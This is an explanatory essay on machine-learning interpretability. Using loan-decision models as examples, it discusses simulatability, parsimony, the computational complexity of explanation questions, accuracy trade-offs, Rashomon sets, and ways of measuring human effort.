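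A logistic regression on 500 plain features can be decomposable, since each part makes sense by itself, but few people would want to compute a prediction from it by hand. By contrast, anyone can apply the lender's one-split rule on a "stability index" in a second without knowing what the index means. Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily engineered features like this index to match the performance of deep networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed features. A modeller who chooses a linear model for its transparency may therefore end up with inputs that nobody can interpret.

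Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model was produced. For a linear model, Lipton says, we understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will reach a unique solution. (The lasso with two identical features is an exception, as we have seen.) He says that nobody can give such a guarantee for modern deep learning. The guarantee matters to someone who wants to retrain a model automatically on new data, but it doesn't help a loan officer with one fixed model, who can simulate the lender's rule equally well however it was made.

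Researchers do not always keep these meanings apart. Billa and colleagues cite Lipton's categories but apply "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open, including the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the outcome for a new case from the most similar cases on file. By this definition, a neural network with published weights would also seem to qualify, since every step can be inspected. A model that is open in this sense can still take a great many steps to run. With the stroke data, a person using the plain form of the nearest-neighbour method would have to compare each new patient with all 12,586 patients on file.

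### The clerk with the worksheets

Simulatability looks far too easy to achieve if a person only needs to be able to carry out the calculations.

1. A model is simulatable if a person who has the input and a full description of the model can carry out every calculation and arrive at the prediction.
2. A trained neural network consists of numbers, and running it takes multiplications, additions and a few simple functions. A person can do each of these on paper, to any precision that matters.
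3. One prediction takes a finite number of these operations, so a person with enough time and paper will reach the end.
4. Every neural network is therefore simulatable.
5. If simulatable models are interpretable, every neural network is interpretable, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

A clerk could carry out such a calculation by following worksheets with lines such as "multiply box 14 by 0.83 and add the result to box 212". If the last box contains a 1 after a million lines, a colleague refuses the applicant a loan. Even after making no mistakes, the clerk couldn't say which facts about the applicant mattered or what would have changed the answer, and might not know that the worksheets have anything to do with loans.

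Labels such as "income" and "age" on the input boxes would not help much, because the clerk would still have no idea what box 212 stands for. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) describes a similar problem for the people who build neural networks. They have every weight and every elementary operation of a trained network, and can compute anything they like about it. Yet Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody they know feels they grasp how the processing works, and that apart from pointing at the weights, they cannot say how a network tells a cat from a dog. Researchers have since explained some small circuits, including the one that closes quotation marks in the sparse code model, but they went beyond the clerk's procedure by finding out what the circuits' components do.

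Lillicrap and Kording think a compact description is missing. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to never lose, and a person who knows them understands how to play. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks that recognise everyday objects are similarly hard to compress, because much of the information they must store consists of arbitrary facts about the world.

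One reply to the objection is to restore the time limit in the first premise. If the clerk needs ten seconds to do the multiplication and addition for each weight, a network with a million weights takes ten million seconds, or about 347 eight-hour days, which is not a reasonable time for a loan decision. The time limit blocks the conclusion that every network is simulatable, but it doesn't explain the clerk's ignorance. A network with 30 weights takes only five minutes, and the clerk could finish the calculation and still know just as little.

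Murdoch and colleagues call a model simulatable only if the intended reader can "internally simulate and reason about" its entire decision-making process. This definition excludes the clerk, who does neither. They describe the requirement as a very strong constraint, which a model can generally meet only if it has few features and the underlying relationship is simple.

I think this is closer to what people want from an interpretable model, but the definition now depends mostly on "reason about", and Murdoch and colleagues provide no test for that. Anyone who meets the definition already understands the model, so simulatability can no longer explain why some models are easier to understand than others. The definition would be more useful with a list of questions, besides what the model outputs, that a person who can reason about the model should be able to answer.

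### Questions that are harder than the prediction

An applicant refused a loan would probably ask what they need to change. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyses how hard it is to answer this and some related questions for different classes of models. The models have yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output.

Take an applicant of the original lender for whom L, D and Y all hold, so that the prediction is default.

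- The *minimum change required* is the smallest number of features that must change to reverse the prediction. Here it is two, since the applicant has to lose L and also either D or Y.
- A *sufficient reason* is a set of the applicant's features that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. The smallest one here is L alone.
- *Counting completions* means fixing some features and counting how many of the possible cases get a positive output. If we know only that D holds, three of the four possible applicants default.

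A computer can calculate the output of any of these models quickly, but the other questions vary in difficulty. In the table, "easy" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The remaining entries are standard classes of hard problems. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, as is a counterexample for a coNP-complete problem. Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are probably harder still. Barceló and colleagues call the points scores "perceptrons".

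| Question | Decision trees | Points scores | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output? | easy | easy | easy |
| Would changing at most k features reverse it? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions are positive? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

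The methods for the easy cases show how a model's form helps the reader. To find the minimum change in a tree, the reader starts at the leaves and works upwards, recording at each split the fewest changes that would lead to the opposite prediction. For our applicant, the split on Y gets a 1, because changing Y leads to repayment, and the split on D also gets a 1. At the top, the branch for applicants with late payments contains only a leaf that predicts default, so the applicant has to change L and then make one more change, which gives 2. With the points score, the reader starts with the features that contribute most to the current prediction. The applicant has 4 points and must fall below 2. Dropping L leaves 2 points and dropping D as well leaves 1, so the minimum is again 2 changes.

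Probably no method can avoid an enormous search for every neural network. A clerk could try every possible change and run the network each time, but changing up to five of 100 features gives 79,375,495 different inputs. Each run might take a reasonable time, but the whole search would not.

Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more interpretable than another on a given question if the question falls into an easier complexity class for the first type. By this definition, trees are more interpretable than neural networks on every question except computing the output. The results for trees also hold for more general diagrams in which branches can rejoin. Points scores are more interpretable than networks on three of the questions, but not on counting completions.

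Small sufficient reasons are easier to find for points scores than for trees, but completions are easier to count for trees, so neither model is better overall. Counting completions is hard for scores only when the weights have many digits. It is easy when the weights are small whole numbers, as in the lender's score. For neural networks, counting is hard even with small whole-number weights.

These complexity classes do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer analysis and an additional unproven assumption to show that finding the minimum change is harder for a certain type of network with 36 layers than for the same type with 6.

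These results describe how the work grows with model size in the worst case, so little can be concluded from them about a person reading one small model. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, yet a person can find it in the lender's tree at a glance. A task that is easy for a computer can also be a lot of work for a person. The method for finding the minimum change goes through every split in the tree, whereas a prediction needs only one path, so model size matters again even when the run length is short. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and they note that their comparisons depend on the choice of questions.

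Still, the results show that being able to run a model is different from being able to reason about it. Experiments on people can also test the two abilities separately. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), for example, tested participants on both simulating a model and answering "what if" questions about it.

### Executing a model and guessing its output

So far, the reader has always had the full model. Many experiments that claim to measure simulatability give people much less than that.

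Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tasks that later researchers took up. In *forward simulation*, people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an explanation, an input and an output, and say what must change for the model to give a different output. The second task is close to the minimum-change question above. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted both tests to work whether the explanation is the model itself or a post-hoc account of a black box. If it is the model itself, forward simulation means executing it. Otherwise, people have to guess the output.

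Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They tested undergraduates on neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases without referring back to the examples. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and made their predictions again. Participants never saw the networks' weights. Before seeing any explanations, they were right about 63% of the time on the reviews and 71% on the income data across the forward and counterfactual tests.

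Under Lipton's definition, a person would have to step through the calculations of one of these networks to simulate it, so a score of 63% from someone who has never seen the weights is irrelevant. Hase and Bansal treat simulatability as a matter of degree, and under their definition a model can become more simulatable without changing. They report that LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a short weighted sum, raised people's prediction accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points. LIME cannot make a network more simulatable in Lipton's sense, because a person would still have to do the same calculations to run it.

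Mistakes also mean different things in the two tasks. Someone with the full description and enough time can always get the right answer, so a wrong one suggests a slip or too much work. After seeing only 16 examples, a person can reason perfectly and still be wrong, because many different models would fit those examples. If the model is usually correct, a person can also guess its outputs well without learning anything about it, by working out the true answer in each case. Hase and Bansal prevented this by balancing the cases the model got right against those it got wrong. They also kept the explained examples separate from the test cases, because an explanation such as LIME's often reveals the output.

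In research on language models, "simulatability" has moved further from Lipton's meaning. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measures the counterfactual simulatability of explanations. A model answers a question and explains its answer, and annotators judge whether the two together imply an answer to a new question. If they do, the researchers check whether the model gives that answer. If they don't, the new question counts as unsimulatable. Here simulatability is a property of the explanation, and the annotators reason from it without calculating anything in the model.

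*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines simulatability as how well a model's outputs can be predicted when its explanations are available. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares the predictions that people and language models make before and after seeing explanations. This usage is understandable, since nobody could execute a large language model by hand in a reasonable time. But a good score in one of these experiments is no evidence that a person could work out the model's prediction from its description. Someone who can execute a model perfectly may also be bad at guessing its output without the description, as the clerk would be.

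### Parsimony without simulatability, and the reverse

It is tempting to treat a short model as automatically simulatable. Billa and colleagues, for example, describe symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, as aiming at simulatability by looking for parsimonious expressions. But a formula can be short and still be very hard to calculate. Suppose a lender estimates the risk of default from the number of late payments, x:

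risk = exp(−exp(2 − exp(x/3)))

This model has one feature and is easy to describe, since more late payments mean a higher risk. The risk is about 7% for no late payments, 61% for three and over 99% for six. But hardly anyone could work out the 61% with pen and paper, because the calculation takes three nested exponentials.

There is some evidence that nesting is what makes such formulas difficult. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 334 responses to an online quiz about randomly generated formulas. Some questions asked people to pick the output for given inputs or the right graph, and others asked about the formula's behaviour, such as whether it was bounded. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and fitted a linear model to the result, as a percentage:

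score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Size is the number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations are powers, roots, sines and cosines, and a nesting is one of these applied directly to another. Adding "+ x" to a formula lowers the predicted score by 0.9 points, while wrapping one non-arithmetic operation directly in another lowers it by 8.6. The exact figures warrant some caution because the model explains only about half of the variation, and the score combines answers to two types of question with people's confidence. But the number of components alone would clearly have been a poor predictor of people's performance.

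The reverse case is a tree with a separate leaf for every combination of 20 yes-or-no features. It has 1,048,575 splits and would fill thousands of pages, but with page references at each split, a loan officer could reach any prediction by answering 20 questions.

| Model | Model size | Work for one prediction | Parsimonious? | Simulatable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's tree | 3 splits | at most 3 questions | yes | yes |
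| The formula with nested exponentials | 1 feature, 2 constants | 3 exponentials | yes | no |
| The full tree on 20 features | 1,048,575 splits | 20 questions | no | yes |
| A dense neural network | 1,000,000 weights | 1,000,000 multiplications | no | no |

Two of these verdicts could change. The full tree is simulatable only if we judge by run length. Murdoch and colleagues would have to reject it, because nobody can reason about a million splits. The formula would become simulatable if the lender calculated the risk for each number of late payments and printed the results in a table, because the officer would then only have to look up a row.

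## Why neither criterion measures accuracy

Suppose that 100 of a lender's 1,000 past applicants defaulted. A model that predicts "no default" for everyone has no coefficients, splits or rules, and a loan officer can give its prediction without reading the applicant's file. The model is 90% accurate on these applicants but identifies none of the people who defaulted.

The model "everybody defaults" is just as short and just as easy to apply, but it is 10% accurate. Swapping the outputs of any model that answers yes or no doesn't change the number of components or steps, but it changes the accuracy from a to 1 − a. A measure based only on a model's size, or on the work of simulating it, therefore cannot show how accurate the model is.

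Parsimony and simulatability describe how a model relates to its reader, not how accurately it predicts. A recession might make the lender's rule much less accurate even if its wording stayed the same. A reader may still notice that a simple model is wrong. If the lender swapped the rule's outputs, an officer would see it approving people with several late payments. But the officer would be relying on knowledge of borrowers, as the doctors relied on their knowledge of asthma, and readers can also miss errors in a simple model.

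### Predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy

Murdoch and colleagues judge an interpretation by three standards. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the world, and descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation fits the model. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about.

The empty model has perfect descriptive accuracy, because "it predicts repayment for everyone" describes it completely and correctly. Its predictive accuracy is 90% on average. Its relevancy is close to zero, because the lender wants to know which applicants are risky.

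Murdoch and colleagues treat sparsity and simulatability as forms of *model-based interpretability*, in which the modeller restricts the form of the model so that people can read it. This restriction can either lower or raise predictive accuracy. If the outcome depends on only a few features, limiting the number of features can keep noise out of the model and improve its predictions.

Beyond good average accuracy, they also require that errors not fall mainly on one class of cases and that predictions stay much the same after small changes to the data. The empty model fails the first test because it is wrong about every defaulter and right about everyone else.

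A common score that exposes this failure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged applicants who default) with recall (the share of defaulters whom the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose another model flags 150 applicants, 80 of whom defaulted. It makes 70 false alarms and misses 20 defaults, so it is 91% accurate, barely better than the empty model. Its precision is 53% and its recall is 80%, which gives an F1 of 0.64. The empty model has a recall of zero and, by convention, an F1 of zero.

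### Error and size in one objective

Since neither criterion includes accuracy, modellers who want both have to combine them. The usual way is to choose the model that minimises

error + λ × size

The lasso and tree pruning, described earlier, both have this form. Two more recent methods apply it directly to quantities a reader might care about. For a sparse scoring system, a points score with small whole-number weights, the error is the share of cases misclassified and the size is the number of non-zero weights. For an optimal sparse tree, the size is the number of leaves.

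An optimal-tree algorithm searches for the best tree overall instead of picking one split at a time, as the usual tree algorithm does. It uses the penalty per leaf, λ, to rule out most candidates without examining them. If λ is 0.01 and the best tree so far has an objective of 0.11, no tree with 11 or more leaves can beat it, because the penalty alone would be at least 0.11.

A lender might have to choose between three rule lists. The empty list has an error of 10%, a list of 3 rules has 8%, and a list of 12 rules has 7%. The table gives the objective for three values of λ.

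| λ per rule | No rules | 3 rules | 12 rules | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.100 | 0.0815 | 0.076 | 12 rules |
| 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.106 | 3 rules |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.190 | no rules |

The longest list beats the 3-rule list when 0.07 + 12λ < 0.08 + 3λ, which means λ is below about 0.0011. The 3-rule list beats the empty list when 0.08 + 3λ < 0.10, which means λ is below about 0.0067. Above that, the lender gets the empty list, which predicts that nobody defaults.

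λ is the number of extra errors, as a share of all cases, that the lender will accept to get rid of one rule. Among 1,000 applicants, the first three rules prevent 20 errors, or 6.7 each. The other nine prevent 10 more, or about 1.1 each. Whether a rule that prevents one error is worth reading depends on what errors cost the lender and what rules cost the reader.

Neither criterion settles this, because parsimony favours the shorter list whatever its error, and simulatability at most limits the list to the number of rules an officer can apply in the time available. Modellers often try several values of λ and keep the one whose model predicts best on data held back from training. If the error rates in the example came from such data, this procedure would select the 12-rule list, even if nobody had time to read it.

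### Whether simplicity costs accuracy

In the example, every gain in accuracy requires more rules. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real problems. According to *Improving Explanations* (2026), some hold that simpler models are less accurate because of their simplicity. Others reply that the trade-off makes sense in theory but seldom appears in practice, largely because nobody has an objective measure of interpretability.

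The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate prediction generally requires complex models, and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Cynthia Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that another of Breiman's observations undermines this claim. He had noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. If there are many good models, Rudin argues, some of them are likely to be simple.

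Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the idea into mathematics. For a class of models F, the Rashomon set contains every model f that satisfies

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Here L is the average error on the training data, f* is the model in the class with the lowest error, and θ is a tolerance the modeller picks. Suppose the 12-rule list is the best rule list the lender can find. If θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set includes the 3-rule list but not the empty list.

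In their main argument, they compare a complex class of models with a simpler class inside it. They assume that for every good complex model there is a simple model with similar outputs, and that a small change in a model's outputs causes only a small change in its error. The simple model is then almost as good as the complex one. A large Rashomon set can contain many good models whose outputs differ greatly, and each of them has its own simple model with similar outputs.

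This conclusion depends largely on the assumption about neighbours. If a simple model lies close enough to the best complex one, a good simple model exists however small the Rashomon set is. The size of the set matters more when simple models are thinly spread. In one example from Semenova and colleagues, the complex class has 100,000 models, 1% of them good, and the simple class is a random sample from it. A sample of 526 has a probability above 99% of containing at least one good model. If only 0.1% of the models are good, the sample needs about 5,000 models to reach that probability. Semenova and colleagues admit that the example is artificial, since nobody chooses a class of simple models at random.

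Rudin uses noise to explain why Rashomon sets are often large. When outcomes are partly random, complex models do worse on new data, so modellers move to a simpler class, in which a larger fraction of the models are about equally good. Noise also directly narrows the gaps in error between models. If noise flips a random 30% of yes-or-no outcomes, a model's error changes from e to 0.3 + 0.4e. Two models with errors of 2% and 6% on the clean outcomes would then have errors of 30.8% and 32.4%, so the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1.6.

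Rudin and her colleagues acknowledge limits to the argument. Rudin exempts image recognition and language, where complex neural networks dominate, on the grounds that the outcomes there are not noisy. A picture of a chair, for example, always contains a chair. Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, so they suggest running several standard methods on the data as an indirect test. If all the methods perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for a simple model is more likely to be worth the effort.

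In these results, a "simple" model is one from a smaller or less flexible class, which is not necessarily easy for people to read. The class also has to suit the problem. A points score can represent the rule about five of nine warning signs exactly, but a modeller who searched only among trees with ten splits could not find that rule, even if there were many good points scores.

### Evidence for and against a trade-off

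Credit scoring provides some of the best evidence for Rudin's view. She recounts that Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman in 2001 that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test data. One of his scorecards slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin wrote with nine colleagues, presents a single decision tree for a FICO dataset. The tree is about 72% accurate on both training and test data, which is comparable to the best black boxes.

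An interpretable model can also help people improve the data. Rudin's team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York manholes from very noisy records, some going back to the 1880s, and found that complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because power engineers could understand the logistic regression, their comments helped the team correct the dataset and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate.

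Older comparisons across many datasets support a similar conclusion. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The paper recommends starting with a simple model and adding complexity only if careful measurement shows a benefit.

More recent comparisons are less favourable to simple models, at least linear ones. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods for tabular data on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected 10 wins for every loss. The best linear model scored 919, and the top method, a neural network called RealMLP, scored 1,569. With that 650-point lead, RealMLP should win about 98% of comparisons between the two.

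Complex methods have also kept improving. In one table of *TabAbax* (2026), a neural network called TabPFN-2.6 scores about the same as CatBoost, a leading method that combines many trees, and both score well above linear models. In a separate table covering 51 datasets and 99 methods, the newer Kumo-Tabular leads TabPFN-2.6 by 380 points. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks hadn't "made a dent" in many noisy problems. That claim needs to be tested again with models like these.

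These ratings are based on the number of wins, not their margins, so the differences between models may be too small to matter to a lender. Rudin would also object to the comparison with plain linear models. She considers them too simple for most problems because they can't represent, for instance, a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off. Her idea of a simple model is one that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes generalized additive models and carefully optimised trees.

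That reply does not cover *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which compared a black box with a generalized additive model. The black box scored an AUC of 0.917 and the additive model 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the additive model ordered about 17 fewer pairs correctly in every 1,000. The paper counts this as a real loss of accuracy. The evidence supports trying a simple model first on noisy tabular data, but not a general rule that simplicity never reduces accuracy.

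### A benchmark of interpretable models

Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models only with one another. Their benchmark can therefore show how much accuracy depends on which interpretable model one chooses and on the model's size, but not how much accuracy one loses by avoiding a black box.

The datasets came from a public collection of real-world tables. The researchers split each dataset four times into training data (50%), validation data (25%) and test data (25%). For each split, they tried up to 50 settings per method, kept the one that did best on the validation data, and retrained the model with a 300-second limit. They limited trees to a depth of 6 to keep them readable. A method's score on a dataset was its median over the four test sets.

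In regression, where the outcome is a number, the score was R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. In classification it was F1, which is zero for a model that predicts that nobody defaults. The explainable boosting machine, a generalized additive model that builds its curves from many small trees, did best in both.

| | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
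| Datasets | 137 | 79 |
| Highest ranked | explainable boosting machine | explainable boosting machine, by a small margin |
| Next | symbolic regression, additive neural network, polynomial lasso | no clear order among logistic regression, two kinds of tree, additive neural network and nearest neighbours |
| Lowest ranked | linear models, ordinary trees, nearest neighbours | naive Bayes |

Symbolic regression ranked below the boosting machine, but the difference in their raw scores was not statistically significant.

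The regression results were also easier to predict. Billa and colleagues described each dataset by properties such as its number of features and how closely it followed a straight line. They then trained a second model to predict the average score from these properties. This model explained 64% of the variation in average score among regression datasets but only 28% among classification datasets. For classification, they advise training several models and comparing them.

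The effect of model size on accuracy varied by model family. The lasso used fewer coefficients than ordinary linear regression with no significant loss of accuracy. Adding powers and products of features to the lasso improved its predictions but produced far more terms to read.

In this benchmark, optimal sparse trees had far fewer nodes than ordinary trees, but they were slightly less accurate and took roughly 100 times as long to train. The accuracy result does not fit well with Rudin's claim that there is a world of difference between optimised trees and those from the usual algorithm. The depth limit may have helped the ordinary trees by stopping them from growing large enough to overfit badly.

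Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but less well against other methods on larger ones, and more training time did not help. The formulas stayed short even when there was enough data to support longer ones, so Billa and colleagues suspect that the selection criterion penalised complexity too heavily.

### Whether simpler models generalise better

A modeller who doesn't care whether people can understand a model might still prefer simple models, believing they predict new cases better. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos examined this belief in *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery* (1999). He accepted that if two models have the same error on new cases, one should choose the simpler, because simplicity is desirable in itself. But he rejected the claim that if two models have the same error on the *training* data, the simpler one will generally do better on new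 cases.

One of his objections concerns a standard guarantee from learning theory. Suppose a modeller fixes a set of M models before seeing any data, then tests them all on n cases. With probability 1 − ε, every model's error on those cases is within

√((ln M + ln(2/ε)) / 2n)

of its true error. With 10,000 cases and ε = 0.05, the margin is 2.3 percentage points for a thousand models and 4.0 points for a trillion. Only the number of models appears in the formula. A thousand enormous neural networks, chosen in advance, come with the same guarantee as a thousand short rule lists. Semenova and colleagues use bounds of this kind, and they note that "simpler" there means only that the model comes from a smaller set.

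Domingos blamed overfitting on searching through too many models, which can happen even when every model is small. Suppose a modeller tries 1,000 unrelated one-question rules on 100 applicants whose outcomes are coin tosses. By luck, the best rule will be right for about 66 of them, but it will be right for only about half of new applicants. Domingos also cited experiments by Geoffrey Webb, who added splits to finished decision trees without changing their performance on the training data. On average, the larger trees predicted new cases better.

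Later work on neural networks has strengthened his case. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to training images and found that standard networks could learn them all. The networks were therefore flexible enough to fit pure noise, yet when trained on the correct labels, they predicted new images well. In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (2019), Mikhail Belkin and colleagues increased the number of parameters in several kinds of model. Error on new data peaked around the point where a model could just fit its training data exactly, then fell again as the model grew, a pattern called double descent.

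This is possible partly because a parameter count can greatly overstate how flexible a model is in practice. Suppose a modeller adds 999 copies of the only feature in a linear model. If all 1,000 weights start at zero, gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, will divide the original coefficient equally among them, and the predictions will not change.

Double descent also weakens one step in Rudin's account of noise. She expects poor results on new data to lead modellers to choose a simpler class of models, but a modeller training a neural network might get better results from a larger one.

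The evidence from interpretable models is mixed. Semenova and colleagues fitted trees and polynomials of increasing complexity to 52 datasets. Every time, the training error fell at first, then levelled off as the fraction of models nearly as good as the best began to shrink. The complexity at that turning point was often a good choice for predicting new data, which suggests that adding more gained little.

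Billa and colleagues ran a harder regression test, leaving a quarter of the range of outcomes out of the training data and testing the models on that quarter. The lasso held up relatively well, while its polynomial version, which has many extra terms, dropped in the rankings. But ordinary trees also dropped, despite their limited depth, and the explainable boosting machine stayed among the top performers, along with symbolic regression, which produces short formulas.

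## What human effort is and how it can be measured

Sankaran cautioned that simulatability also does not specify how much effort a prediction takes. Effort here means the time, attention and working memory a reader uses to reach a given simulation accuracy on a given task. Simulation accuracy is how often the reader's answer matches the model's output, and working memory is the small store that holds information while a person uses it.

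By this definition, the effort a model requires depends on more than the model itself. For example, a loan officer has the lender's decision tree printed on a card. The applicant has fewer than two late payments, a debt ratio above 40% and a new account, so the officer answers three questions and reaches the prediction "default". Each row of the table changes only one thing about this situation.

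| What changes | New situation | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | three questions |
| Input | the applicant has two or more late payments | one question |
| Representation | the card shows the points score | three checks, a sum and a comparison |
| Task (verify) | a colleague says the debt ratio and young account are enough for "default" | two checks |
| Task (what if) | the officer must say which single change would lead to "repay" | up to three changes to try |
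| Reader's knowledge | the officer knows the rule by heart | three facts from the file, no card |
| Aids | the file gives debts and income but no ratio, and there is no calculator | three questions and a division |
| Accuracy required | being right about seven of the eight kinds of applicant is enough | one question |

In the last row, the officer asks only about late payments and predicts repayment if there are fewer than two. This shortcut fails for only one kind of applicant, the kind in the example.

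The input matters even more in models that add up the contributions of many rules. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) argues that the work of tracing a prediction depends on how many rules apply to the case, which varies from case to case. Some of those rules can concern the same features and push the prediction in opposite directions, so the reader cannot take any one of them as the model's conclusion.

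Readers also differ in ways a designer cannot change. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) reviews evidence that people vary in how able and willing they are to use background knowledge to make sense of technical detail.

### Learning a model and using it

A person needs effort to learn a model and then more for each prediction. Suppose an officer takes 10 minutes to memorise a rule and then 5 seconds to apply it to each applicant, whereas reading the rule off a card takes 20 seconds per applicant and no preparation. For n applicants, memorising takes 600 + 5n seconds and using the card takes 20n seconds, so memorising saves time only if there are more than 40 applicants.

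People spend effort both learning a model and using it, so experiments can rank two models differently depending on when timing starts. If participants practise first and the researchers time only the later predictions, a model that is slow to learn but quick to use will look easy. This measure would miss nearly all the effort of an applicant who contests a single decision, because that effort goes into learning the model.

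### Working memory and chunks

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller observed that people can repeat back about seven items from a list they have just heard. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four when people cannot rehearse the items or group them. Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) tested how many variables people can relate at once. They asked people with statistical training to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on others. Performance was worse with four variables than with three, and no better than chance with five.

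These numbers are hard to turn into a maximum number of features for an interpretable model, mainly because the limits apply to chunks, and a chunk is whatever a person remembers as one unit. The letters F, B and I are one chunk to someone who knows of the agency and three to someone who doesn't. *Nested Episodic State Topology (NEST)* (2026), which restates a psychological theory of mental load in terms of graphs, counts the smallest number of stored chunks that covers everything relevant to the task. For a new loan officer, the lender's rule involves three separate facts. An experienced officer may think of a high debt ratio on a young account as a single familiar type of borrower, which leaves two chunks.

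The number of items also matters less than how much they depend on one another. *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (2024) attributes this point to cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed to study teaching. The earlier rule that predicts default if an applicant has at least five of nine warning signs has more features than Miller's limit, but the officer can go through the signs one at a time and needs to remember only the count so far. A rule with only five signs would be much harder if the meaning of each sign depended on the other four.

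People do not have to hold a printed model in memory. Limits on memory therefore matter mainly for Lipton's stricter version of simulatability, in which a person contemplates the entire model at once, and for people who have to work without a printed copy.

Cognitive load theory divides load into three parts. *Intrinsic* load comes from the task, *extraneous* load comes from how the information is presented, and *germane* load is the work of building new knowledge. The lender's tree and points score represent the same function, so a difference in effort between them is largely extraneous. Learning the rule by heart is germane load, which an employer may be willing to pay for.

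### Response time and errors

Response time, the simplest measure, is the time a person takes to answer after seeing a case. It includes time spent reading, hesitating over the buttons and being interrupted. People take longer when they are careful and less time when they give up, so a quick answer can mean that the model was too hard to follow.

The error rate rises when people give up, but someone who tosses a coin is still right about half the time on a yes-or-no question, and someone who always answers "repay" does better than that if the model usually predicts repayment. The error rate also cannot distinguish a model that takes five seconds to work through from one that takes five minutes if everyone answers correctly.

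Researchers therefore need both measures, and then they have to weigh one against the other. Suppose people take 20 seconds to read a prediction from model P and are right 90% of the time. With model Q they take 35 seconds and are right 98% of the time. If a misreading takes c seconds to repair, the expected costs per prediction are

P: 20 + 0.10c

Q: 35 + 0.02c

Q takes less total time than P when 0.08c is more than 15, which means c is above 187.5 seconds. If a wrong answer leads to an appeal that takes half an hour to sort out, P takes 200 seconds per prediction on average and Q takes 71. If a colleague notices each mistake and corrects it in a minute, P takes 26 seconds and Q takes 36.2.

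Q's readers may have taken longer because they were more careful, rather than because Q is harder to read. If P's readers had checked their answers twice, perhaps they would also have taken 35 seconds and been right 98% of the time. To separate the effect of the model from that of the reader's caution, an experimenter can set the same deadline for both models and compare errors, or preferably try several deadlines and compare the curves of accuracy against time.

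### Ratings of workload

Researchers can also ask people how hard they worked. The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed in 1988. According to *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025), it breaks workload into mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, performance and frustration.

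In the full version, respondents also go through all 15 pairs of components and pick the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a component becomes its weight. Many researchers skip this step and average the raw ratings, which can give a very different score. Here is an invented example for one loan officer:

| Component | Rating (0–100) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
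| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 |
| Performance | 30 | 3 |
| Temporal demand | 20 | 2 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The raw average is 40 and the weighted average is 56. A combined score also mixes causes, since a slow computer raises it through frustration and a difficult model raises it through mental demand.

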